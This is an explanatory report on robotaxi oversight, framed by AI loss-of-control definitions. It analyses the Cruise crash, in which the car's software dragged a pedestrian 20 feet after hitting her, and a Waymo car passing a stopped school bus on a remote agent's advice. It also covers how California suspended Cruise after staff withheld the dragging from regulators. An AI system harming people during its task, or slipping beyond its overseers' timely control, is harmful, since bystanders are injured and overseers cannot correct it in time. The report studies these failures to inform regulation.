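# Robotaxi crashes as early warnings of AI failure: loss of control and the thresholds for deployment and intervention

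## How robotaxis are run and overseen, and what losing control of one means

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software instead of a person. Passengers hail one through an app, and the driver's seat, if there is one, is normally empty. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and the carmaker Tesla are trying to catch up. In China, the internet company Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go.

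Robotaxis are AI systems that act in public, in large numbers, around people who never agreed to deal with them. When one goes wrong, there is often video and usually a report to a regulator, and someone has the legal power to take the fleet off the road. We can therefore ask how much a fleet does wrong, and for how long, before anyone stops it, which is hard to ask about most AI systems.

### How the car drives

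An automated driving system (ADS) consists of the sensors, computers and software that together drive a vehicle. Its makers design it for particular roads, speeds and weather, called its operational design domain (ODD), and it should not drive outside that domain.

A robotaxi drives by repeating a series of steps many times a second, starting with sensing. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, and compares the result with a detailed map made in advance. Tesla relies on cameras. The software uses this information to work out where the car is and what surrounds it, such as a cyclist or a parked van. It predicts where each of these will be over the next few seconds, plans a path and speed that avoid them, and turns the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. Some companies build a separate module for each step. Others train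 a single model to turn sensor data into driving commands, and some mix the two designs, according to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*.

A self-driving car can detect a person and still fail to predict her path. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in the evening. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (Brookings, 2024) recounts that the software labelled her first an unknown object, then a vehicle and then a bicycle, and never predicted her path. By the time the software detected that a collision was coming, the situation was beyond what Uber's engineers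 had set the automated braking to handle.

When an ADS meets a situation it cannot handle, or when a part fails, it should bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop, usually but not necessarily at the side of the road. Waymo's cars have to do this unaided because nobody on board can take over. The manoeuvre still carries risks. The software may choose a bad place to stop, such as across a tram line or in front of a fire engine. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, a car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet while trying to pull over after the impact.

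### What remote staff can and cannot do

Robotaxi companies also employ people in distant offices to help the cars, though most of them do not drive the cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote assistance staff do not watch any car continuously. When the software cannot resolve a situation, the car sends a question to a person, and the software may use or reject the answer. About 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

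The car normally does its own steering and braking. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but that nobody had ever done this outside training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). By contrast, Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, as Markey's office found in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an inquiry into seven companies. Baidu also uses remote driving on freeways when needed.

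Distance limits remote help because it delays communication between the car and the agent. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office collected average delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the industry, and a worst case of 500. It also cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds is enough to make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has worked out how long a delay makes remote advice dangerous.

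The network delay is probably a smaller problem than the time the agent needs to respond, though. An agent who was busy with another car must read the question, study the images and decide, while a driver has only a second or two to react when a child runs into the road. Remote assistance therefore suits situations in which the car can wait, and is close to useless in an emergency.

Remote assistance sometimes gives the wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Every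 company had assured Markey's office that its cars would disregard dangerous advice, but this car followed it. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at out-of-date images. The first explanation seems unlikely, because the gap in US licensing that the office had found at Waymo concerned overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help. Cruise's cars needed assistance every four to five miles in late 2023. By Waymo's own numbers, its fleet was driving over four million miles a week with about 70 agents on duty around the clock, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent worked. If Waymo's cars had needed help as often as Cruise's, each agent would have handled about 75 requests an hour. That is just possible if most requests take a few seconds, but a lower rate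 seems more likely.

Several companies told Markey's office that if the connection drops, the car goes to a minimal risk condition and waits. His staff pointed out a weakness in this plan, which assumes that the car can get safely off the road when remote help is unavailable.

### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 cars in February 2026 to 4,000 by October 19, and the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives the reported target for the end of 2026 as 8,000. On September 1 the service covered 13 metropolitan areas, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Those are Bloomberg's estimates, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026); Waymo is reluctant to give city-by-city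 numbers. In California, passengers took 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

*Regulating Robotaxis* gives no car counts for the rival services but describes their state in early 2026. Zoox had been offering free rides from a few spots on the Las Vegas Strip since September 2025 and was testing elsewhere. Tesla was running a service in Austin, generally with an employee in the front of each car watching the road and able to intervene. Brookings reported more than 300 driverless cars in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where Baidu operates, in July 2024. Cost may matter more to the future than that older count. Baidu has said it can build a complete robotaxi for less than $30,000, whereas the equipment on a Waymo can cost as much as $100,000.

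A company's robotaxis all run copies of the same ADS, so *Regulating Robotaxis* describes them as having, in a sense, the same driver. This simplifies slightly, because a company may run several car models and more than one generation of software at once. But sharing a driver is the most fundamental difference between a robotaxi fleet and a city's human cab drivers, who each have their own bad habits.

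Suppose the software makes a certain dangerous mistake once in a million miles. An ordinary American driver with the same error rate would make it about once in 70 years. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, so it would make the mistake about four times a week, and more often as the fleet grows. A single outside event can also affect all the cars in one place at once.

The same fact makes repair easier, because a company can send new software to every car it owns, while nobody could retrain every taxi driver in San Francisco overnight. Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses covered 3,067 vehicles in one filing. Still, when a company discovers a danger in its software, every option has a drawback. An immediate update may introduce a new fault. Taking the cars off the road, or restricting where they go, leaves people without rides. Doing nothing risks an injury before engineers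 have a proper fix.

### Who can stop a fleet

The company that owns a robotaxi fleet can stop it faster than anyone else. American law divides outside authority to do so among several bodies, which mostly act after an incident.

*Regulating Robotaxis* argues that it is hard to judge an ADS without watching it on the road for a long time, because routine driving is the easy part and what matters most is how the system handles situations that nobody foresaw. Regulators have therefore come to rely on watching for incidents and responding to them. (One of the article's writers advises the State of California.)

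At the federal level, this job falls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve the vehicles before they go on sale or into service. It has never written a standard for how well an ADS must drive. Companies need its permission only for designs that the existing standards rule out. Zoox obtained such an exemption in August 2025 for its purpose-built vehicle, in which passengers sit facing each other.

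NHTSA can demand crash reports, investigate, and seek a recall. The process is usually slow and fairly cooperative. The agency opens an investigation, exchanges data with the company and discusses remedies, and the company then declares a defect and issues new software. This kind of recall doesn't necessarily require any car to go to a garage or come off the road. In the school bus case, NHTSA opened its inquiry on October 17, 2025, and Waymo notified the agency of the recall nearly eight weeks later.

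States can act more bluntly. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. It can refuse a permit, and can suspend or revoke one if it finds that the vehicles "are not safe for the public's operation". It can also limit a company's operations without suspending it. In the summer of 2023 it made Cruise halve its fleet, about two months before suspending the company altogether. In November 2026 it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

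Arizona, the other early home of robotaxis, requires much less. A company must file a plan for dealing with the police and a written statement that its cars comply with the relevant laws and can reach a minimal risk condition. The state can suspend a car's registration if the car is mechanically unsafe and endangers people, but its statute gives officials no specific power to set their own safety standards.

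To run a robotaxi business in California, a company needs a license from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) as well as a DMV permit. The CPUC leaves driving safety to the DMV and concentrates on passengers: how they find the right car, how they reach a person during the ride, and what happens if a stranger threatens them. Its approval can come months after the DMV's. The DMV approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory on November 21, 2025, but the CPUC did not clear it for paid rides until August 14, 2026, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

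The same decision shows how little say cities have. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled Waymo cars might block its buses and trolley tracks, and that local governments should have a say in whether robotaxis come at all. Waymo replied that the commission had already rejected a municipal veto because it would produce a patchwork of local rules. The commission's staff set the protest aside without deciding whether the agency was right about the trolleys. They found that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that local control should be addressed in a general rulemaking. In August 2023, the commission had also voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo expand over the objections of San Francisco and Los Angeles.

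The NTSB has the least power of the national bodies, though its knowledge of an accident is often the most detailed. It collects evidence, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them.

### When control is lost

Whether anybody had control when a robotaxi went wrong comes down to three questions:

1. Did the car's own fallback end the harm?
2. Could a person step in before the harm happened?
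3. Could the operator stop or correct the whole fleet?

A failure is contained if the car's fallback, or the operator, ends the harm before it grows or recurs. Control is lost when neither the fallback nor the people responsible can stop or correct the behaviour in time. Timing matters because someone can eventually switch off nearly any robotaxi, but that may be too late to prevent an injury. The third question also differs in scale from the other two, because it can concern the whole fleet. Even if nobody could have prevented a particular crash, the failure can still be contained if the company corrects the fleet before the same thing happens again.

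The NTSB found that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked, hit a child and stopped almost immediately. The child had minor injuries, and the car's own braking prevented further harm. A remote agent then called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb. This help was useful, but no remote human could have prevented the child's injuries.

In the 2018 Tempe crash, Uber's software did not brake in time. Uber had put a safety driver behind the wheel to intervene in such cases, but she was looking at her phone and looked up only about one second before impact. A person who can intervene is a weak safeguard unless something keeps their attention on the road.

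The Austin school bus incident is harder to classify. The car hurt nobody, so the incident is a precursor, meaning a harmless event that exposes a fault which could do harm. The car had correctly stopped, but a person stepped in and caused it to pass the bus illegally. This happened a month after Waymo had told NHTSA of its recall, so the correction to the fleet had not yet ended the pattern.

People who work on AI governance use "loss of control" for something much worse. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in the first *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, reserved the term for hypothetical futures in which one or more such systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tightened the wording to require that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible", and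 judged that current systems lack the capabilities to cause this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) kept the 2025 phrase. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the stricter definition suits emergency planning because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks.

No robotaxi comes near that standard. The software is built for one job, and a company or a state can regain control with an update, a tow truck or a suspended permit. When a robotaxi fails, people may lose the chance to act before the harm happens, but they can still act afterwards. Under the governance definition, loss of control means losing that ability to act afterwards.

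Safety engineers use a weaker definition than either. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from an established method of accident analysis in which control is lost whenever a system leaves its safety limits. By that definition, the Austin car was out of control as soon as it moved past the bus. This is a sensible way to look for causes, but it would put every illegal pass in the same category as a fleet that nobody can stop.

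Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found such disagreement wherever they looked. In the car industry, "loss of control" can mean a skid, in which the vehicle rotates off the driver's intended path. They worried that loose usage would lead people to raise false alarms, and proposed three degrees based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They draw the line between "deviation" and "bounded" at the level of a national emergency, so even the death in Tempe counts as a deviation.

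## The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, second by second

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, had run driverless taxis in San Francisco since September 2021. At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, one of its cars, with nobody aboard, hit a woman whom another driver had just knocked into its lane. The car stopped, then drove on with her underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Cruise itself. In January 2024, the company filed a report on its conduct with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, which has an attached analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both firms were working for Cruise. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published version blacks out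 even the number of cameras on the car.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has done the most to make these documents usable. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) merges their scattered timelines into one, and his *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) retells the events more plainly. He advises readers to assume that both firms presented Cruise's case as favourably as they could. If they did, their findings against Cruise deserve the most weight.

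### The sequence

The robotaxi was waiting in the right-hand lane at a red light to cross Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan on its left. The light turned green and both cars accelerated. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. She was apparently signalling to that traffic and did not look towards the Nissan.

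The times below are Exponent's, counted from the moment the robotaxi first touched her. The first two speeds are Koopman's readings from Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds from contact | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
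| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 |
| +5.8 | The software registers a wheel problem and starts to stop the car | 7.7 at most |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, 20 feet further on | 0 |

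### What went wrong before the impact

The software detected the woman 38.3 seconds before contact, when she was still on the sidewalk, and tracked her continuously until just after the Nissan hit her. It correctly predicted that she would be out of the Cruise car's lane before the car reached the crosswalk. Based on that prediction, the car more than doubled its speed while she was walking in front of it.

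Koopman thinks this may have broken California's rules of the road, which require a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else the pedestrian's safety requires. The wording is open to interpretation, and the police cited the Nissan's driver and the woman. His engineering argument is stronger than his legal one. If the woman had noticed the Nissan coming, she might have run back to the kerb, across the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi's extra speed left it less time to react to any such surprise.

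By 4.8 seconds before contact, the software was predicting paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision. But it compared each path only with the robotaxi's own planned route and, according to Exponent, never accounted for a collision between the two. So when the Nissan struck her in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, the robotaxi held its speed for about a second and then gently accelerated.

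At that moment the car was still roughly 75 feet from the point where it would hit her. Exponent concluded that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a brake command as late as 0.78 seconds before contact, with 21.5 feet to go, would have stopped the car in time, even allowing for the delay in the brakes.

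The software also lost track of her. Its tracking became intermittent within a second of the Nissan's impact, presumably because a person tumbling over a car looks and moves little like a person walking. It last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Koopman describes this as essentially forgetting a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away.

The car eventually braked for her as an unidentified object in the road. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, because the software treated an unknown object as a possible person. But she landed in the lane at the last moment when braking could have prevented contact, and the software took another half-second to command it. The car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Some delay is a deliberate trade-off, since a car that brakes instantly for every doubtful object will also brake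 when nothing is there and risk being hit from behind. Even so, a slightly quicker response would probably have reduced her injuries.

### How the fallback dragged her

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a type of stop based on how severe it rated the impact. A frontal impact with a pedestrian called for an emergency stop. A side impact was rated less severe and called for an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to get out of traffic.

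The software used its tracking data from just before the impact to work out which side of the car had been hit. By then the woman was so low and close to the front of the car that its lidar could barely detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, when she was actually in front of it. Exponent called this error the root cause of the dragging.

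The error that mattered at this stage was the software's mistake about her location. Its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference, because it responded to every object that was not a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian.

Even then the car should not have needed to move. It was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane between it and the kerb, which met the requirement for where to stop. But someone had mislabelled the edge of that lane in the car's map, so the software searched for a better place to stop. It seems that either a correct reading of the impact or a correct map would have kept the car where it was.

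The stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. The woman's feet and lower legs were sticking out near the left rear wheel, in view of a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them. Koopman suspects that its training data contained no pictures of legs protruding from under a car.

The car could have kept looking for a place to stop for up to 100 feet, but it stopped after 20 because the pedestrian's body was interfering with its wheels. The traction control activated at 3.8 seconds, and two seconds later the mismatch between the left rear wheel and the others had grown large enough to trigger a different fallback. According to the programmer Dan Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car had diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. Exponent called the response an "immediate stop", but Koopman observed that Cruise's documents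 describe this mode as gradual. The timings support him, because the car took another three seconds to halt from a speed at which hard braking takes about half a second.

### Why investigators found no broken part

Exponent found no evidence that any sensor, computer or other hardware had failed, and found no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car was eight months old and had about 5,000 miles on it. That morning it had signaled that its right front camera needed recalibration, and technicians had recalibrated the camera and tested it.

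This means only that the car did what its designers had built it to do, not that the design was safe. Engineers call the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that every component works as intended but the intended behaviour is unsafe in some situation the design did not cover. Pulling out of traffic after a minor bump is reasonable, but nobody had made sure that the car would not do so with a person underneath.

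The mislabelled map is the failure most like an ordinary mistake, but Koopman argues that maps will always contain errors, so a system has to be safe despite them.

The whole driverless fleet had the flaw. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 systems and estimated that all of them had the defect. The recall dealt with how the cars behaved after a collision. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, Cruise told the agency that a car with the new software would have stayed still on October 2. That is a real repair, but only of the dragging. NHTSA's summary mentions no change to the way the cars accelerated towards people in crosswalks or ignored collisions in the next lane. Cruise had gone out of business by the time the agency closed the case.

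### Was it reasonable to expect better?

Cruise blamed the Nissan's driver for the crash. In the blog post that accompanied the investigators' reports, it described a hit-and-run driver who launched a pedestrian into the path of its car, "which unavoidably struck her". The day after the crash, Cruise staff had prepared an answer for NHTSA about why the car had not braked in anticipation. They wrote that it would not be reasonable to expect that the Nissan would hit the woman and that she would then flip over it and land in the robotaxi's lane.

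They were blunter in private. In an exchange in Luu's notes, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the California DMV "a little unrealistic" for thinking the car should have anticipated the Nissan's collision. The vice president for government affairs complained that the DMV's officials asked "insane hypotheticals", and the lawyer agreed. Neither was an engineer, so their remarks are poor evidence of what was technically feasible. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

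Part of this defence is sound. The crash would not have happened without the Nissan, whose driver never stopped. Cruise's chief operating officer suspected that a Cruise car in the Nissan's place would have stopped without hitting the woman. This is plausible, since the software had tracked her well until the Nissan struck her.

Koopman answered that the Nissan's driver had no part in the dragging, which began after the robotaxi had stopped. He also argued that the general hazard was foreseeable, even if the details were not, because pedestrians do get thrown into other lanes. Nobody can predict where a person will end up after such a collision, he said, and the car could have slowed down for that reason.

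He also rejected rarity as an excuse. Serious harm on the roads is always rare per mile, which is why statisticians count deaths per 100 million miles. Cruise said that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That is doubtful because NHTSA eventually counted three collisions in which Cruise cars had injured pedestrians. Even if it were true, five million miles is a short distance for a large fleet. Waymo's fleet in early 2026 would have covered it in about nine days.

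Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, assuming that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact in two seconds, the fast end of that range, would have braked 0.9 seconds before contact, just in time to stop. Most drivers would have been slower, so Exponent's "probably" seems fair.

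Koopman objected that Exponent kept changing the standard. Exponent credited the robotaxi with a machine's precision when it accelerated towards a person, then excused its late braking because a human could not have reacted faster. The human comparison is generous, since the industry promotes its cars as having superior sensors and superhuman reactions.

Exponent was clear that an alert and attentive human would have known that they had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Some human drivers do not meet that standard, and the Nissan's driver had just failed to. Exponent's finding is still the most damaging in the analysis, because it comes from Cruise's own consultants and concerns the part of the crash that had nothing to do with the Nissan.

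### Did anyone have control?

The car's first fallback caused the second injury. The car would have done less damage if it had switched itself off after its first stop. The second fallback, for a suspected wheel fault, ended the dragging, but only because the woman's body happened to obstruct a wheel. The software never identified a person under the car as a reason to stop.

A person could not have stepped in before the harm happened either. The car notified Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona within seconds of the impact but moved without waiting for a reply. The dragging had already begun when the staff connected.

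What the remote operators saw is uncertain. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator said that "you could see and hear the bumps" and another that the car was already pulling over. Koopman infers that the remote staff knew of the dragging almost at once. But Quinn Emanuel never managed to interview either operator, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw. Either way, they had no time to prevent the dragging.

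Cruise could have stopped the whole fleet but chose not to. Contractors at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the night of the crash. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director who had reviewed the remote centre's data told colleagues that the car had driven on, apparently with the woman beneath it. Early that afternoon, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked senior managers whether to ground the cars until an emergency fix was ready. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding them, given the fleet's overall safety record, according to Quinn Emanuel.

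So hundreds of cars stayed in service with a rule that Cruise knew had just made one of its cars drag someone down a street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, largely because the company had failed to tell officials about the dragging. The failure was not contained, because the harm grew after the first impact and Cruise did nothing in those weeks to remove its cause. None of the investigators described a second dragging during that time.

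### What Koopman would change

Koopman's main recommendation is that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be underneath it. If the software cannot establish that, the car should wait for a person. He is suspicious of the phrase "minimal risk condition" for the same reason.

A robotaxi that waits in place after a crash can block the road. San Francisco had complained for months about robotaxis blocking traffic and fire engines, and Koopman speculates that this pressure led Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. The published part of the investigation neither confirms this nor rules it out. Collisions with pedestrians are much rarer than ordinary stalls, so a rule that made cars wait only after a possible injury would block few roads.

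Other lessons apply earlier in the sequence:

- The car should slow down for a person in a crosswalk even when the software is confident that she will be gone in time.
- It should treat a collision in the next lane as a danger to itself and everyone nearby.
- If a pedestrian disappears from tracking, the software should assume that she is still close by.

These come from hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go badly wrong and require a safe response to each case, however rarely it occurs in the training data. None of them requires the software to predict this particular crash. Koopman could not tell whether Cruise had identified the risk of dragging someone and accepted it, or had never thought of it.

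Koopman also found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as a minor collision and took two hours to upgrade it to a major one. Staff abandoned the company's written response plan as "too manually intensive". Koopman wants companies to rehearse emergency procedures with the contractors who would carry them out, and to ground the fleet automatically after a severe injury.

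His most expensive proposal is to keep a safety driver in the car until the technology is more mature. That would probably have worked here. The robotaxi moved off 1.83 seconds after hitting the woman, and by then an attentive driver could have felt the impact and had a foot on the brake. But a safety driver may be looking at a phone, as in the Uber crash in Tempe.

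## How California came to suspend Cruise

San Francisco officials had been asking the state since early 2023 to slow Cruise down, which they had no power to do themselves. Most of their complaints were about cars stopping in the wrong place rather than hitting people. In August the state gave Cruise more freedom, then halved its fleet eight days later. On October 24, 22 days after the dragging, it suspended the company's driverless permits.

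### What the city counted

In December 2022, Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and trams, and two other city bodies protested. They had found 92 unplanned stops in 911 calls made between May 29 and December 31, 2022, or about three a week. Cruise's cars made the "large majority" of these stops, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023).

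By August 7, 2023, San Francisco fire crews had filed 55 reports of driverless cars getting in their way, most of them since April, according to Mission Local (2023), a local news site. They used a form for "Unusual Occurrences" until June, when the department renamed it "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", Mission Local found. One car drove through emergency tape into a street full of fallen electrical wires and carried some of them off on its roof. Another parked with a tire on a fire hose. Twice, a robotaxi blocked a firehouse driveway and a different station had to send the ambulance, according to *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* (Firehouse).

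SFMTA's broadest tally was nearly 600 incidents since driverless service began in 2022. The agency compiled it from 911 calls, staff reports, social media and the press, and its spokesman told The Frisc, another local news site, that the tally was "by no means 100 percent accurate".

The city could not turn these counts into rates because the companies withheld the mileage driven in each neighbourhood as a trade secret. It also had to count the stalls itself, since the companies had to report collisions but not stalls. The real number of stalls was probably higher, because people don't call 911 every time a car briefly blocks a lane.

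### The vote of August 10, 2023

Before the vote, Cruise could already run driverless cars throughout San Francisco at any hour, as long as the rides were free. It could charge only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and in part of the city (CPUC, 2023). The commission's decision therefore affected fares more than where the cars could drive, but paying customers gave Cruise a reason to put many more cars on the street.

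The commission agreed that blocked fire engines and badly placed stops were hazards, and wrote that near misses "may be important leading indicators" of serious incidents. It still approved the expansion. The commission gave three reasons in its resolution: Cruise had supplied the complete and reasonable passenger safety plan that the commission's rules required, the DMV was responsible for the cars' technical safety, and the incidents the city cited were "anecdotes" that did not amount to a robust set of facts.

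San Francisco had also calculated that Cruise's cars were in injury collisions much more often than human drivers. The commission fairly objected that the figures covered only six months and an estimated 790,000 miles, too little to compare with a national average. But it relied on the same short history when it wrote that Cruise had "maintained a good safety record", and it did not count the lack of data against Cruise's application. Commissioner John Reynolds, who voted for the expansion, acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to judge the cars against human drivers.

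Reynolds had been Cruise's managing counsel from 2019 to 2021 and did not recuse himself. The Frisc reported that he justified his vote by pointing to regulators' power to keep the companies in check afterwards. But the commission had never decided when it would use that power. In 2020 it had declined to set performance targets until the industry was more mature, and it now declined to cap the fleet. Its rules also set no number of blocked fire engines at which it would refuse approval.

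### The fire truck and the halved fleet

The day after the vote, a group of Cruise cars stalled and blocked streets in the North Beach neighbourhood. On August 16 the city asked the commission to pause the expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023).

On August 17 a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck that had its siren and red lights on, injuring the robotaxi's passenger, InsideEVs later recounted. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise complied. Waymo, which had received the same permission from the CPUC, faced no new limit.

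The DMV's quick response supports Reynolds's argument to some extent. Shaun Kildare, of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, was less impressed, telling The Frisc that "waiting for crashes to happen isn't the way to go about safety." Halving a fleet should roughly halve the number of incidents, but it doesn't change the software. The remaining cars all still had the rule that would make a car pull over with a person underneath it.

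Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin wrote to NHTSA on September 19, asking it to collect more detailed data on Cruise and Waymo. They cited about 50 fire department incidents that year, according to *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023). Meanwhile, the DMV was again discussing growth with Cruise, and its director, Steve Gordon, was due to visit the company's offices on October 3 to talk about expanding the San Francisco fleet.

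### Who at Cruise knew

Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise traces how knowledge of the dragging spread through the company after the crash. At 3:45 a.m., engineering director Matt Wood raised it in an online channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed it at a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting attended by more than 100 people. At 6:25, the chief operating officer told six other senior leaders about the dragging, including Vogt, the chief executive. Three minutes later, employees received the complete 45-second video from nine cameras, which shows the dragging.

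At 6:45 Cruise's senior leaders discussed whether to correct the statement the company had put out overnight, and decided that editing it would damage their credibility. The statement's account ended before the dragging, but the press office was falsely telling reporters, "The AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." Staff kept repeating this claim into the afternoon and showed reporters a video that stopped at the moment of impact. *Forbes* first reported the dragging on October 6, after a local politician had described it.

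Cruise's executives were preoccupied with a different error, this one in the early news stories, which, like the fire department's statement, had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. One vice president wrote that the company was "under siege". Their complaint about the coverage was reasonable, but it led them to treat the crash as a dispute over who had hit the woman first.

Some of the Cruise employees who spoke to officials did not know all the facts. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he had learned of the dragging only around noon. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, said she first noticed the car's second movement while showing the video to the mayor's adviser. More than 100 employees had the information by then, but nobody had made sure that those briefing officials had it too.

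### What Cruise told each agency

Cruise planned to play the full video at all its October 3 meetings and wait for questions. The table is based on Quinn Emanuel's account.

| Agency | What happened on October 3 | When the agency saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Cruise played the video twice over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | That morning, at least in part |
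| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and nobody mentioned the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| DMV and highway patrol | The two sides disagree about which video Cruise played; nobody mentioned the dragging | October 13 |
| CPUC | Cruise telephoned with a summary that left out the dragging | October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, and Cruise confirmed the dragging when asked | That afternoon |

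The Cruise team that briefed NHTSA knew it was leaving out the dragging. At a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called it the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone asked. Nobody asked, because Wood's home internet connection failed and the officials never saw the dragging. Wood also said that nobody would want a car to move while a person was trapped beneath it. He was probably talking about the rescue, but an official could easily have concluded that the car had stayed in place. Nobody corrected that impression in the meeting.

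According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage Cruise showed at its meeting with the department ended with the car's first stop, and the department learned of the second movement only from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees who attended told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the full video, with glitches, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer did not establish which account was right.

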